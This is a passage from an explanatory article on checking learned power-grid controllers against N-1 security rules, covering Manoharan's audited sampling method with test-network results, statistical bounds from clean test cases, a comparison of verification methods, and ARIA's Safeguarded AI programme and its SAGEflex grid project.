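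Manoharan, who works at EPRI, shows why this fails with a new controller. The controller chooses different operating points from those in the historical data, and if it loads the grid more heavily, outages with the same score cause more overloads. The limit was for 15 per cent of the skipped outages to cause an overload, but with the historical threshold, between 50 and 86 per cent did so on two of the three test networks. Updating the threshold as results came in helped, but not enough. On a stressed model of the European grid, the linear estimate predicted no overload for 97 per cent of the outages that caused one.

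The method Manoharan proposes, audited selective verification, takes new evidence from every schedule:

1. Score every outage with the linear estimate.
2. Pick a random sample of outages, ignoring the scores, and run a full AC power flow on each.
3. Start with the lowest scores and raise the skipping threshold as long as the sample shows, with 90 per cent confidence, that at most 15 per cent of the outages below it cause an overload.
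4. Fully check every outage above the threshold, and skip those below it that are not in the sample.

The sample comes from the schedule the controller has just proposed, so it reflects any change in the controller's behaviour. If the linear estimate is poor, the sample will include low-scoring outages that cause overloads, so the threshold stays low and the program checks more outages. This takes more computing time but does not weaken the guarantee.

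| Test network | Single-line outages | Share that cause an overload | Share fully checked | Overloads among those skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 118-bus | 173 | 63% | 71% | 1.2% |
| IEEE 300-bus | 268 | 4% | 25% | 0.5% |
| PEGASE 1,354-bus (Europe) | 1,749 | 34% | 47% | 0.3% |

For PEGASE, Manoharan gives the share fully checked as 47 per cent in two places and 23 per cent in another. The higher figure fits the paper's claimed overall saving of 29 to 75 per cent.

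To test a real change of controller, Manoharan replaced a simple dispatch rule on the 300-bus network with an optimiser that minimised cost and ignored N-1. The share of outages that caused overloads rose from 30 to 61 per cent. The threshold based on the old rule then let through 16.6 per cent, just over budget. The audited method let through 4.3 per cent, but it had to check 84 per cent of the outages. The optimiser was conventional, and Manoharan leaves testing a learning-based controller to future work.

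The guarantee is far weaker than N-1, which allows no single outage to cause an overload. On the 300-bus network, the method skips about 200 outages, and the guarantee would still hold if about 35 of them caused overloads. At the measured rate, about one would. Manoharan presents the method as a screen, not a replacement for full checks where the rules require them. The method also saves only about two seconds on that network. It would be more useful for pairs of outages. The PEGASE network has about 1.5 million pairs, and checking them one after another would take at least five hours.

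### What 3,000 clean cases prove

If a controller violates the specification in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n random cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent bound after 3,000 clean cases, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1 per cent.

Suppose each case is a five-minute interval in which an auditor checked the schedule against the full N-1 list. A year has 105,120 such intervals, so a violation rate of 0.1 per cent still allows 105 in which the schedule violates N-1.

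The 0.1 per cent bound does not restrict when the 105 intervals occur, but their timing affects the harm because a blackout also requires a component to fail. If the intervals are spread evenly over the year, a line failure in the three-line network would coincide with one about once in 330 years. If all of them, almost nine hours in total, fall within one storm that raises the failure rate a hundredfold, a line failure would coincide with one about once every three or four years.

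Reducing the bound to one interval a year would take about 315,000 clean cases, or three years of operation with every interval checked. If the developers retrained the controller during that time, the count would have to start again.

### Which parts of the specification remain untested

| Method | Contingencies (C) | Limits (L) | Actions after a failure (A) | Conditions (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
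| Full check of each schedule | All listed ones | Flows and voltages once the grid has settled | Only those the program simulates | The measured or forecast state |
| Neural-network proof (Giraud and colleagues) | None | Flows, voltages and generator limits | None | Every demand in a chosen range |
| Barrier function and reachability (Albustami and colleagues) | None shown, only forecast errors | Frequency and voltage, not line ratings | Smooth control, not switching | Disturbances within stated bounds |
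| Audited sample (Manoharan) | Single-line outages, with some violations allowed | Line ratings only | None | The proposed operating point |

None of the three published methods tests D, the supply lost. Manoharan also leaves out outages that cut off part of the network, although these are the ones that directly disconnect customers.

Combining the methods would cover more of the specification. A program could check every outage for each schedule while a barrier filter handled frequency between schedules. Someone would still have to prove that the two work together, because a filter that orders extra power to support the frequency could overload a line that the schedule had kept within its limit.

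### ARIA's programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a general version of this process. In the 2024 thesis, AI systems help write the model and specification and search for the proof. A small, formally verified program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Besides real-time grid balancing, Dalrymple listed demand forecasting, keeping network models up to date and planning new lines as possible applications.

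Balancing the grid is expensive enough to make this worthwhile. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost in Britain at £7 billion for 2022/23, and in 2025 Dalrymple put it at over £3 billion a year.

In a 2025 essay, Dalrymple argued for provable limits. He noted that tests leave gaps and warned that fixing one failure can cause another. For example, a rule that stops an AI from shutting down a power station when demand is high could also block a necessary emergency shutdown. Under his proposal, operators would also monitor the grid continuously to confirm that it still matches the model used in the proof.

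The programme changed course that November. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so funding a team to develop specialised machine learning seemed less useful. The leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and other infrastructure now rely on.

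Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 sets out a plan to start with cybersecurity and move to other fields as the tools mature. It still lists energy dispatch, forecasting and transmission planning as possible applications. Ammann warns that it may not be feasible to find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She suggests training AI to find certificates (such as barrier functions), which are much easier to check than to find.

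The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to hold another call for applications that year. The current call offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million for cybersecurity products, and its next deadline is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

SAGEflex, the programme's grid project at Oxford, works with electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, which can shift when they use or supply power. There are too many of these devices to control from one centre, so the project uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to work together. Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* describes plans for rigorous safety specifications, a graded set of test problems and software for comparing solutions.

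PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two outputs from 2026. One is a training method for coordinating large numbers of devices within network limits, and the other uses reinforcement learning to adjust the power use of AI data centres when the grid's frequency changes. The page lists no formal proof for either.

Controllers like these can also create a new contingency. If one faulty instruction switched on 300,000 car chargers of 7 kW each, demand would jump by 2,100 MW, more than the generation Britain lost on 14 March 2025. A list of only equipment failures would omit this event, so the specification has to add the controller's failure to C.

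### Is a proof against N-1 worth having?

One argument in favour is that an automatic N-1 check with complete data could have given advance warning of blackouts such as the one in 2011. Manoharan adds that no operator will hand control to a learned policy without evidence that it respects N-1. A proof would also help after an accident, because investigators could rule out some kinds of error and concentrate on the model, the measurements and the specification.

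The argument against proving that a controller meets a rule is that the proof carries over every mistake in the rule, such as Spain's 435 kV voltage limit. Ammann argues more generally that as AI does more of the work in automated proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully. Operators may also watch a certified controller less closely than an uncertified one.

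Both arguments are sound, and they support using the proof to reject bad schedules, but not accepting a schedule on the proof alone. How much protection the proof adds also depends on how close to the N-1 limits the controller runs the grid. Suppose operators usually run the three lines at 700 MW, and a new controller runs them at 799 MW. Both schedules pass, but the controller uses spare capacity that might have helped the grid survive a failure nobody listed. Engineers can compare how close the controller and the operators come to the limits over the same months. Keeping the controller at 700 MW would cost about £3,000 an hour at the earlier price difference of £30 per megawatt-hour.
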